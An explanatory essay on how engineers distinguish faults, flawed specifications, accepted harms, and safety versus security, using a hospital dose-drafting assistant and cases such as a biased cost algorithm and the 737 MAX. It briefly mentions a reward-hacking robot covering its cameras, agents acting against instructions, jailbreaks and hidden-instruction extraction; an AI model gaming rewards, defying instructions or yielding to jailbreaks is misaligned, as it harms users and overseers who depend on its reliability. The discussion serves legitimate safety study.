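Engineers have separate words for the steps that led to this draft. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes them from an international vocabulary for software engineering. The programmer's mistake is an error, the missing conversion in the code is a fault, and the draft of 770 milligrams is a failure. The fault might stay in the code for years without causing a failure if nobody on that ward weighs patients in pounds, and a pharmacist might catch the failure before it injures anyone.

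A malfunction can become an accepted harm once people know about it. Kroll and colleagues discuss the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed or injured several hospital patients in the 1980s. Its designers were overconfident, and operators and regulators assessed the risks so poorly that they ignored or discounted the incidents. The first overdose was an unforeseen malfunction, but the later ones look more like a known fault left in place, at least for anyone who had received the earlier reports and could have stopped the treatments.

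### A specification with the wrong target

American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs, who then get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

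Suppose two patients are equally ill. One can easily get to a doctor and will cost $12,000 next year. The other has trouble getting care and will cost $7,000. If extra help goes to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, only the first patient gets it. A better prediction wouldn't help the second patient, because the predicted cost of $7,000 is already correct.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. But Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that hospitals and insurers use such tools on more than 200 million people in the United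 States.

The algorithm had not malfunctioned. Its job was to predict costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that it did so equally well for Black and White patients. Engineers would say that it could pass verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, but not validation, which checks whether it meets the need it was built for. Even a fairness test could have missed the problem if it only compared how accurate the cost predictions were for each group.

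Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't see that their choice of target was hiding it. That makes the harm the result of a flawed specification rather than an accepted side effect. If a hospital read the study in 2019 and kept using costs as a stand-in for need, the harm from the same algorithm would be an accepted side effect, because the hospital would know whom it was leaving out.

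### How car standards divide the work

Carmakers have separate standards for malfunctions and for functions that work as intended but aren't good enough. *Functional safety* (ISO 26262) covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour in a car's electrical and electronic systems. *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448) covers hazards that arise because the intended function or its implementation is inadequate. Braun and colleagues note that both standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

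Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. If the car hits someone because a loose connector cut off the camera, ISO 26262 applies. ISO 21448 covers the case where the camera and software have no faults but can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun.

Engineers look for these hazards in different ways. For the connector, they can list the parts, ask how each could fail, and unplug the camera to see what the car does. For the low sun, no part has failed, so they have to search for situations that the car can't handle. ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. The hardest task is to find hazardous situations that nobody has thought of. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as not watching the road because the car usually brakes by itself.

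One accident can involve both kinds of hazard. Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings and the software pushed the nose down as its specification required. The sensor malfunctioned, but the specification was also flawed because it let the software rely on a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing, under business pressure, had suppressed many safety activities and told regulators that the subsystem's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, which pilots did not know about. An investigator who asked only whether the plane had malfunctioned would have missed the flawed specification and Boeing's decisions.

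The line between the two standards also depends on how ambitious the specification is. If it requires the car to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, then missing one in low sun departs from the specification and looks like a malfunction. If it only requires the car to detect pedestrians in normal light, the same miss looks like a limit of the intended function. A company could therefore avoid having failures counted as malfunctions by promising less in the specification.

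### Harm that the makers accept

American airbags in the early 1990s had to protect an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a seat belt. A bag that inflates hard enough to do that can kill a small child in the front seat, and engineers knew this before airbags became common. Some children died in minor crashes in which the bag worked as designed. Carmakers and regulators had gone ahead with airbags because they saved many more people than they killed.

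That may have been a good reason, but malfunctions didn't cause the deaths. A carmaker that blamed malfunctions would have sent its engineers to look for a defect that didn't exist. In 1997, American regulators instead changed the rules so that carmakers could fit less forceful airbags.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, draw a similar distinction using an oven and a car. A company sold a gas range that cooked well but scorched the floor beneath it because the design lacked an adequate heat shield. They call this a misfunction because the product does its job but also has a harmful side effect that it could have avoided. Engineers know that cars pollute, yet people don't say that a polluting car is misfunctioning. They argue that the difference depends on whether a comparable product without the side effect is available. Other ovens don't burn the floor.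 If clean cars become as cheap and convenient as petrol ones, people may start to see pollution as a misfunction too.

People sometimes knowingly accept side effects they could avoid, so avoidability is a poor test of whether they accepted one, though it is a good test of whether they should. The hospital that rounds doses up to whole vials could easily avoid the resulting overdoses by wasting more medicine. Calling the overdoses a misfunction would suggest that the assistant has a design flaw, when the hospital knowingly accepted them to save money.

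Acceptance also has to be specific. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. The benefits may well justify some harm, but this remark alone doesn't specify which harms people would be accepting, how many there would be or who would suffer them.

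### Why meeting the designer's intent is not safety

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers often confuse safety with getting a system to do what people want. The definition of value alignment she criticises is designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. To an engineer, this is a kind of system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's needs. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, even when it meets all its requirements. In her view, treating the two as the same has allowed developers to "abdicate safety".

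One of her examples is a self-driving car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane. A safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that swerves in front of a motorcyclist to reach the correct lane meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

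The passenger wants to make the turn and may never think about the motorcyclist. To write the safety requirement, engineers have to ask who could get hurt when the car changes lanes. Similarly, doctors might ask for a dosing assistant that drafts quickly and agrees with their usual prescriptions, but someone else has to ask which patients those prescriptions would harm.

Designers can add a safety requirement to the specification, such as that the car must spare the motorcyclist, so that meeting their intent includes being safe. But Khlaaf argues that even a specification written to prevent harm needs a separate risk assessment, because a complex system can cause harm in ways its designers haven't explored. The health-cost algorithm supports her argument, since its developers cared about bias but still chose a target that produced it.

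The argument is strongest when alignment means doing what the developer asked for. Some researchers use the term for something more demanding, such as a system that would notice that cost is a bad measure of illness and point this out. Such a system could catch some flawed specifications, but the hospital would still need evidence that it did so reliably.

Khlaaf also says alignment should not count as a subset of safety, which seems too strong. An assistant that ignores its instructions will also ignore the instruction not to exceed the maximum dose, so research on getting AI systems to follow instructions can prevent injuries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition counts such research as AI safety. Kroll and colleagues are closer to Khlaaf. They complain that many current approaches, including alignment, confuse safety with better functionality and pass responsibility to front-line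 developers and consumers.

### Definitions built on "unintended" harm

An influential definition of AI safety is based on intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, helped set the field's early technical agenda. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote its concern with "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. They also quote a definition from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, under which AI safety research identifies the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems.

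"Unintended" covers more than malfunctions here. For example, the 2016 paper describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, and so might cover its cameras. The robot would be following its reward function, but not doing what its designers intended. The health-cost algorithm also fits this definition.

On a natural reading, the definition excludes harm that somebody accepted or wanted. Suppose the hospital doesn't realise that rounding up doses will hurt frail patients. The overdoses are unintended, so they are a safety problem. If a pharmacist then warns the hospital and it carries on, the same overdoses might, strangely, stop being a safety problem because the hospital now knows about them. Defenders could reply that foreseeing a harm isn't the same as intending it, since the hospital intends to save medicine, not to hurt anybody. But they need to state that distinction,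 because "unintended behaviour" suggests a surprise, and it isn't surprising that an assistant rounds doses up when told to.

Whether a harm is a malfunction also depends on whose intentions count. If the supplier meant the assistant to protect patients and the hospital told it to save money, the supplier did not intend the overdoses but the hospital accepted them.

Still, unintended harm is worth studying separately. Everyone involved usually wants to prevent it, so researchers can look for a technical solution without first settling a conflict of interests. Better training methods, for example, might stop a cleaning robot from covering its cameras. Stopping a company from selling a product it knows is harmful takes laws, lawsuits or public pressure. Better training could even help the company by making the product do precisely what the company wants.

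This is a reason to divide up the research, but assigning the overdoses to another field doesn't help the hospital's patients. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition has no condition about intent. That suits a safety claim better, because a patient who reads that the assistant will injure at most ten people per million doses will expect the ten to include anyone the hospital injured knowingly.

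### When nobody wrote a complete specification

Asking whether a system met its specification works well for a filter that blocks doses above a listed maximum, but less well for a model that has learned from millions of examples to draft doses.

Habli uses the term "under-specificity" for the gap between people's intentions in deploying an AI system and the concrete specifications that developers use to build it. He says this gap hinders engineers and regulators who need definite safety requirements to test against. For example, a hospital wants suitable doses for its patients, but the developer may have no more precise target than agreement with past prescriptions. Habli warns that clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, may be the wrong benchmark for new or unforeseen situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists defining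 a system's purpose as a research topic, separate from checking whether the system works as specified.

Khlaaf adds that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers can check that the training software ran as written and still not know how the model will dose a patient with a rare kidney disease.

#### Whether software can malfunction at all

Floridi and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, even ordinary software can't malfunction. A camera dysfunctions if it can't take photographs as well as other cameras of the same model. But copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so if one does worse than the others, the fault must be in the hardware. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them, every copy will add correctly, and the mistake is the designer's.

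One of Floridi and colleagues' examples is an update to the online game *EVE Online*. It used a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start up, and several thousand computers would no longer start. There were no normal copies of the update to compare with the bad ones. Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole program can misfunction in a loose sense, if another program for the same job doesn't have the harmful side effect. But they think such cases always come down to errors in design or specification.

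de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument makes two false assumptions. It assumes that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does, whereas modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault. It also assumes that software is self-contained, whereas many people and other programs take part in creating and running it. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. In a post on the website Understanding Software (2025), they add that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

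The dispute affects who is blamed for a failure. If every software failure is a design error, the programmers are responsible for everything except broken hardware. But suppose the hospital's records system starts storing weights to one decimal place, and the assistant reads 70.0 as 700. The records system is working properly, and the assistant worked properly with the old records. It would be unfair to blame the assistant's programmers alone if nobody had told them about the change.

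Nobody designs a learned model's individual responses, so the view that all software failures are design errors fits these models even less well. If the assistant drafts twice the right dose for a patient with a rare kidney disease, whether it malfunctioned depends on what we compare the draft with.

| Standard of comparison | Did the assistant depart from it? |
|---|---|
| The calculations that the trained model performs | No, the computer carried them out correctly |
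| The supplier's training plan | No, the training ran as planned |
| A limit of one dangerous draft in 1,000 | No, if the overall rate is below the limit |
| The instruction to draft a suitable dose | Yes, if pharmacists agree on what a suitable dose was |

The third row is a particular problem because many specifications for learned systems are averages. This limit allows 1,000 dangerous drafts a year, any of which could kill someone while the assistant still meets its specification. At 2,000 a year the assistant violates it, but nobody can tell which 1,000 drafts were the excess.

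When someone says that a learned system malfunctioned, it helps to ask what standard it departed from. The hospital can settle some cases in advance by listing a few things the assistant must never do, such as draft a dose more than twice the standard one without a warning. For other harmful drafts, there may be no fact about whether the assistant malfunctioned, but the hospital can still record that a patient was hurt, what the draft contained, and what a pharmacist would have written.

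### Surgery and weapons

Some designed harm is justified. Habli gives the example of surgery, where a surgeon intentionally cuts a patient for the expected medical benefit. He treats unintended harm as a safety accident and intended, malicious harm as a security event, so the surgeon's cut is neither.

A surgical robot that makes the planned cut has caused intended harm without a safety failure. If it cuts two millimetres too deep, it has malfunctioned. If the surgeon planned the operation on the wrong kidney, the robot may follow its instructions exactly, and the failure is in the plan. Whether a harm was intended is a separate question from whether it was justified. Surgery is an easy case because the patient bears the harm, gets the benefit, and has usually agreed to the operation.

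Weapons are harder. Braun and colleagues consider an air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft or drones attacking a city, and sort its risks into three categories:

- Unintended harm from the system, such as falling debris or a missile that launches by accident.
- Intended harm from the system, namely the destruction of the attacker.
- Harm from the attack itself if nothing stops it.

The military standards that Braun and colleagues examined limit safety to mishaps, meaning harm that designers and operators don't intend. Without that limit, a strict reading of civilian standards would require engineers to reduce all harm a weapon causes, including harm to its targets, and a missile would be safest if it never hit anything. Military decisions and the laws of war govern the intended harm.

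This division of labour is sensible if everyone is precise about what the operators intended. Suppose a missile destroys a passenger plane that its software has misidentified as a bomber. The operators intended to destroy the object on their screen but not to kill passengers. The deaths are unintended harm and belong in a safety investigation, even though the missile hit its target.

Braun and colleagues propose weighing the three kinds of risk together. For example, suppose that an attack would kill 40 people in an undefended city. With the missiles in place, the attack would kill ten and falling debris would kill two. Accidents with the missiles kill 0.1 people a year on average, whether or not there is an attack. If p is the chance of an attack in a given year, the expected deaths are

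without the missiles: 40p

with the missiles: 12p + 0.1.

The missiles save lives overall if 28p is greater than 0.1, that is, if p is above about 1 in 280. A risk of accidental launch that people would barely tolerate in peacetime might therefore seem acceptable in a war. But weapons can take decades to develop, so engineers may have to choose a design without knowing which of these situations it will face.

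The least reliable number in the calculation is p because, as Braun and colleagues concede, risks from an attacker are extremely hard to estimate. The missiles might also change p by deterring an attack, or by making one more likely if they become a target or start an arms race.

The paper holds that this balance isn't an unfair "risk subsidy", because it compares the benefit and the collateral damage within the same scenario. But people who live beside the launcher may get little of the benefit and, unlike a surgical patient, may never have agreed to the risk. The debris is "unintended", but the people who installed the launcher knew that debris would fall on somebody.

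### What the International AI Safety Report calls a malfunction

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a widely used summary of the evidence, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category covers reliability problems and loss of control. The reliability problems include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control.

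This is a broad use of "malfunction". A chatbot that invents a source may be doing what its training rewarded, and an AI agent that acts against its instructions may have no broken part or faulty code. The category makes sense if it means a system did something its developers and users didn't want. It is less useful to an engineer who needs to know whether to fix a bug or change the training.

The report's 2025 edition covered bias, but the new one concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to others. The health-cost algorithm would therefore probably not appear under any of the three headings, although it harmed patients without malfunctioning or being misused.

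Calling a harm a malfunction can also hide that somebody foresaw it. Inside Privacy reports the finding that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. A company that releases a medical chatbot should therefore expect some of its advice to mislead people. Each misleading answer may be a malfunction, but the company accepted that there would be some when it released the chatbot, and patients can reasonably ask how many it accepted.

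## Drawing the line between safety and security

So far, the hospital's overdoses have come from faults, flawed specifications and decisions to save money. Someone who attacks the hospital can cause the same overdoses, and researchers disagree about whether these are failures of safety or of security. They have proposed at least six answers. To compare them, suppose that five things happen at the hospital:

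- A power surge changes a dose in a patient's record from 50 milligrams to 850.
- An outsider breaks into the records and makes the same change.
- A nurse with a valid login asks the assistant how much of a drug would kill a patient, and uses the answer.
- A tired doctor pastes a whole discharge letter into the box for the patient's weight, and the assistant drafts a huge overdose.
- A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, but nobody gets hurt.

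### Accident or attack

The most common rule separates safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. AI security is its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem needs an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a weakness the adversary can exploit. The power surge involves no adversary, so it is a safety problem, while the break-in is a security problem. Habli similarly separates accidents from malicious events.

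This rule exists mainly because accidents and attacks call for different tools. Lin and colleagues give the example of a message that noise could garble or a forger could alter. Noise or a forger could also corrupt the hospital's dose records.

Suppose the hospital stores a check digit with each dose. To calculate it, a computer adds up the digits of the patient's number and the dose, and keeps the last digit of the total. For patient 4172 and a dose of 050 milligrams,

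4 + 1 + 7 + 2 + 0 + 5 + 0 = 19,

so the check digit is 9. If a power surge turns the dose into 850, the digits add up to 27 and the check digit should be 7. The record still has a 9, so the pump rejects it.

This simple method misses some errors, such as 050 becoming 500. Lin and colleagues' example uses a better checksum, a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). If noise scrambles a record at random, a 32-bit CRC fails to detect the error only about one time in four billion.

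But neither method stops a forger who knows how the hospital calculates the check digit. The forger can change the dose to 850 and the check digit to 7, and this will work every time. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI systems. A failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

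To catch the forger, the hospital needs a message authentication code, or MAC, which depends on a secret key as well as the record. If m is the record and k is the key,

checksum = CRC(m)

authentication code = MAC(m, k).

The pump also has the key, so it can recalculate the code and compare the two. A forger without the key has to guess, and if the code is 128 bits long, each guess has about a 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion chance of being right.

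The tools overlap more than the example suggests. The authentication code also detects damage from the power surge, because a scrambled record almost certainly won't match its code. A hospital that can afford only one tool should therefore choose the authentication code. But the code doesn't stop a pharmacist from entering 850, whether by mistake or to kill the patient, because the pharmacist's computer has the key and will produce a valid code either way.

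*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, concludes that whether a rule is a safety or a security requirement depends on the source of risk its writer has in mind, not on its wording. The hospital's filter for doses above the maximum is a safety measure against typing errors and a security measure against forgers, though the code is the same.

#### Intent to do what?

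People can intend an action without intending the harm it causes. A nurse may deliberately skip a second check to save time, and safety researchers study such shortcuts. *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety* (2019) therefore argues that intention alone can't separate safety from security, and suggests distinguishing malicious from non-malicious acts instead, which makes the nurse's shortcut a safety matter.

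Some cases are hard to classify by malice too. Suppose criminals lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom, and a patient gets the wrong dose because nobody can open her chart. This is a security failure under Lin and colleagues' definitions, because the attack was intentional. Habli's distinction depends on whether someone intended the harm. The criminals wanted money and may have hoped that nobody would get hurt, so on a strict reading the wrong dose is an accident.

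*Navigating AI Risks*, a set of slides by Lin (2025), puts causes on a spectrum from pure accident to pure attack: hardware failures, design flaws, negligence, the exploitation of known bugs, and targeted attacks. The line between safety and security falls somewhere after negligence. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became offensive within 16 hours of its release in 2016. Some of those users probably wanted to damage Microsoft and others were just joking, but their messages may have looked much the same.

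### Which way the harm runs

Another rule separates safety from security by the direction of harm, regardless of motive. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, credits the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby with a short version, in which safety concerns harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns harm the environment may do to the system. Maria Line and colleagues in Norway had drawn the same distinction in 2006.

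This rule reflects how the two kinds of engineer work. Safety engineers start with accidents and hazards and ask how the system could cause them, while security engineers start with the system's assets and weak points and ask who could get at them. A safety engineer might never consider the stolen weights, and a security engineer might miss the case of a correct dose that reaches the wrong patient.

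Zhao warns that the rule isn't a complete definition, because harm often runs in both directions. A cyberattack can make a medical device give the wrong dose, so that harm to the system becomes harm to a patient. Safety features such as remote diagnostic connections and emergency maintenance passwords can also give attackers new ways in. If the hospital gives doctors a code to override the dose filter in an emergency, a thief who learns the code can use it too.

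The rule also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is the assistant and its records, a power surge harms it from outside. If the system is the whole hospital, including the wiring, the surge may have started inside it, and the rule gives no clear answer.

Direction alone doesn't separate the power surge from the break-in, because both damage the record and then hurt the patient. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) combines direction with intent to help people who protect critical infrastructure avoid misunderstandings. Its name comes from the two distinctions it uses, system or environment and malicious or accidental. In this scheme, both events harm the system, the surge accidentally and the break-in maliciously. An engineer can specify which kind of harm she means without deciding whether to call it "safety" or "security".

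The British computer scientists Burns, McDermid and Dobson proposed a related distinction in 1992. In their account, the failure of a safety-critical system can harm us directly, whereas the failure of a security-critical system makes it easier for others to harm us. Stolen weights therefore matter even if the theft itself hurts nobody, because the thief can study the model for weaknesses and then attack every hospital that uses it.

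Security specialists don't always follow the direction rule. *AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) divides the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. The third category, protecting people from AI, would be safety under the direction rule.

### Consequences or protected properties

Qi and colleagues also use the direction rule, but they add a distinction based on what each field protects. Safety work tries to prevent bad consequences, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot misleading its users, while security work tries to protect particular properties of a system, such as the secrecy of its training data or its ability to refuse certain requests.

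They apply this to a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules. Critics had pointed out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb were too naive and impractical to be dangerous. That is a good reason not to worry much from a safety perspective, but from a security perspective the protection still failed, because the developer meant the model to refuse and someone got past the refusal.

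Both sides can be right, but the security view was more useful for anticipating future risks, because the same broken protection matters more on a more capable model. Qi and colleagues made this argument in 2024, when they considered the dangers from jailbroken models moderate. Models such as OpenAI's Astra have since become far better at hacking.

Still, someone has to choose which properties to protect, and may choose badly. A supplier could make it impossible to extract the assistant's hidden instructions, but that would not protect a patient who gets ten times the right dose. A property can also fail without causing harm, as when a user tricks the assistant into reciting a warning that is already printed on the medicine's box.

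An advantage of this approach is that one event can involve both a security failure and a safety failure. When the outsider changes the dose, the hospital first fails to protect its records, which is a security failure. The resulting overdose is a harm that safety work is supposed to prevent. Qi and colleagues describe this sequence and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Menon and Vidalis give the example of a security breach that disables a backup system engineers were relying on in case the main one failed.

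### Society's tolerance or an owner's policy

Singhal distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard. A system is safe if its risk is no higher than society will tolerate, and secure if it stays within a policy its owner has written. Computer scientists often formalise such a policy by dividing the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, so that entering any unauthorised state is a breach.

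Suppose the hospital's policy is that only pharmacists may change a dose once a pharmacist has approved it, and that nobody may copy the model. The hospital could enforce this policy perfectly while the assistant injured 30 patients a year. The assistant would then be secure by the hospital's standard but still unsafe. Singhal's example is a gun in a locked safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but the lock doesn't stop the owner from shooting someone. Preventing that depends on laws, training and social norms.

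Singhal adds two contrasts. Safety is a property of the whole system, including its users, while owners often enforce security around a single part. Engineers can also stop safety work once they have reduced risk to a level society tolerates. Security work has no such natural end because attackers adapt, so the owner has to decide how much protection is enough.

In practice, the standards are harder to separate. AI companies mostly set their own limits on catastrophic risk, so a developer that calls its model "safe" may be using an owner's standard. A government can also write society's tolerance into a security policy, for example by requiring hospitals to keep medical records confidential. Singhal accepts that the contrasts don't strictly divide the disciplines. The contrasts are more useful for examining a claim than for classifying an event. If a developer says that a model stayed inside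 its boundaries throughout testing, Singhal's distinction gives readers a reason to ask who set those boundaries and whether the people at risk would accept them.

### Safety as the umbrella term

Many people use "AI safety" to cover attacks and misuse as well as accidents. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as Lin quotes it, defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs, such as giving users dangerous information, "being used for nefarious purposes" or malfunctioning with serious consequences in high-stakes settings. The report defines security much more narrowly, as being "resilient to technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code. The 2026 edition still covers malicious use.

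Patients who read that the assistant is safe are likely to expect this to cover overdoses caused by criminals, unless the hospital says otherwise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also define the field broadly. Even Lin and colleagues accept that a broad meaning can be useful in public discussion and high-level policy.

The danger is that people will use "safety" as a broad term that includes security but work only on safety in the narrow sense. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times but "security" only five times, always in a general context rather than in a discussion of attacks on AI. They also imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security, while the policymakers who write the rules assume that security is a separate subject. Both groups could then leave security out without noticing.

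Some security specialists instead treat safety as one part of security. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both terms inconsistently. It defines security as protecting AI systems from threats, and safety as keeping their behaviour in line with human values and ethics. A buyer who compares two suppliers' "safety" scores therefore needs to check whether both scores cover attacks.

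### Why some engineers draw no line

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) shifts attention from attackers to the system weaknesses that let attacks succeed. A missile crew might fire at a friendly aircraft because a radio failed or because an enemy sent them a false position. In both cases, the crew would fire because they were wrong about what was in the sky, and a second way to identify the aircraft might prevent the mistake.

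The STPA-Sec method applies this idea. Analysts first list unacceptable losses, then the system states that can lead to them. They map who or what controls each part of the system and look for commands that could be dangerous. These steps are the same for accidents and attacks. Analysts add deliberate acts to the list of causes only in the last step, when they work out how each dangerous command could come about.

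At the hospital, an unacceptable loss would be a patient's death from an overdose. A dangerous command would be a record that sets the pump to give 850 milligrams. The hospital could store each approved dose in two separate places and have the pump stop if the copies differ. This would prevent an overdose caused by the power surge or by an outsider who had broken into only one of the two places, and the designers wouldn't need to know in advance which would happen.

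The idea is older than AI safety. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, observed that engineers can apply safety methods to security by treating the unauthorised release of information as the mishap to prevent. Leveson (2020) later proposed a single definition covering both safety and security, arguing that people make definitions and should choose ones that help them solve problems.

This is a sensible way to start a design, but it becomes less reliable when engineers estimate probabilities. If each stored copy of a dose has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year, the chance that independent faults corrupt both copies is about 1 in a million. But an outsider who has the passwords to both places can change both copies, much as a fire could disable all of a plane's landing systems at once. The hospital therefore needs to treat attacks separately when it estimates probabilities,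 even if it has treated them like accidents until then.

Zhao has another reason for keeping the words apart. Engineers usually translate both "safety" and "security" into Chinese as *anquan*, which Zhao thinks makes some problems easier to miss. Suppose a company argues that its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker who got past the check on software updates could install one that changes how the car detects obstacles, so a security threat would undermine the safety argument. Zhao worries that reviewers with only one word for both may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask how the company protects its updates.

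A slogan in this field is that if a system isn't secure, it isn't safe. Zhao takes this to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument, not that safety and security are the same. Khlaaf similarly considers threat modelling generally unsuited to measuring the hazards of AI systems, but thinks its results can feed into a wider safety assessment.

### Five events under six rules

The table applies each rule to the five events. Here, "the system" means the assistant and its records, and we assume that the hospital had no rule against answering the nurse's question.

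| Rule | Power surge changes a dose | Outsider changes a dose | Nurse seeks a lethal dose | Doctor pastes a letter into the wrong box | Thief copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Safety | Security | Security | Safety | Security |
| Direction of harm | Both | Both | Safety | Both | Security |
| Consequences or properties | Safety | Both | Safety | Safety | Security |
| Society or owner | Both | Both | Safety | Safety | Security |
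| Safety as the umbrella | Safety | Both | Safety | Safety | Security |
| No line | A loss | A loss | A loss | A loss | A loss, if anyone listed it |

Most people would call the power surge an ordinary accident. The direction rule also makes it a security matter, because something outside the system damaged the record. So does the owner's policy, because the dose changed after approval and no pharmacist changed it, which put the record in an unauthorised state. This classification is odd, but it can be useful because the security team may be the first to notice the change and needs to respond before anyone knows that a surge caused it.

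The intent rule assigns the outsider's whole attack to security, which works for a hospital deciding who should investigate the break-in. But if the hospital's safety team counts only accidents, its total will leave out a patient who received 17 times the right dose. The hospital should either count the injury or state that its limit excludes attacks, as the longer claim at the start explicitly excluded deliberate tampering.

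**The nurse's case** produces the sharpest disagreement. She intended the harm, so under the intent rule the case belongs to security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, also puts misuse under security. But she attacked a patient, not the assistant. She had permission to log in, and she didn't steal or alter anything. The case therefore doesn't fit Lin and colleagues' own definition of security, which covers attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

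Better passwords wouldn't have stopped the nurse. The hospital could have the assistant refuse such questions, alert a supervisor when someone asks one, and require a second person to approve dangerous drugs. If the assistant already had a rule against answering and she tricked it, she would also have broken a protected property, and under Qi and colleagues' approach the case would involve both safety and security.

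In the doctor's case, nobody attacked anything, so almost every rule classifies it as a safety matter. The direction rule also classifies it as a security matter because the input that disrupted the assistant came from outside. The security label seems wrong for the doctor's mistake, but an attacker could paste in the same letter on purpose. The hospital can prevent both the mistake and the attack by making the box accept only plausible weights. Researchers also disagree about how to classify inputs carefully designed to fool a model.

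**The theft of the weights** is a security failure under every rule that draws a line. Even the umbrella definition of safety doesn't cover it, because copying a file produces no harmful output. Engineers who draw no line count the theft only if someone listed it among the unacceptable losses. A hospital thinking only about its patients could easily forget to list it, although the supplier probably would not.

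No single rule is best for every purpose. Intent is a good guide to choosing between a checksum and an authentication code. When the hospital counts injuries, it should look at consequences, because the patient is hurt whatever the cause. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses two groupings. The survey adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions but arranges its chapters by which problems share the same defences, putting safety with robustness and security with privacy.

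### When nobody knows the cause

A more basic problem with the intent rule is that investigators often don't know what anyone intended. Suppose a pharmacist finds a dose recorded as 850 milligrams when the prescription was for 50. A power surge, a typing error or an intruder could have caused this. Under the intent rule, the hospital can't yet call it a safety or a security event, but it has to decide today which team to send.

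If the checksum doesn't match the record, something probably damaged the record after the computer saved it. If it does match, the wrong dose probably came from a person, who may have been careless or malicious. But an attacker who only wants to disrupt treatment can scramble records at random, which will look just like a failing disk.

It might seem reasonable to assume an accident, since accidents are more common. Suppose the hospital finds 200 corrupted records a year, of which equipment faults cause 198 and an intruder causes two. Faults tend to produce absurd doses that staff notice, so only one in 100 injures a patient. The intruder picks doses that look plausible, and half of them injure someone. The expected injuries are

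from faults: 198 × 1/100 ≈ 2

from the intruder: 2 × 1/2 = 1.

The intruder is responsible for only one in 100 corrupted records but about one in three injuries. If the hospital treats every injury as an accident until someone proves otherwise, it will replace many disks while the intruder continues to corrupt records.

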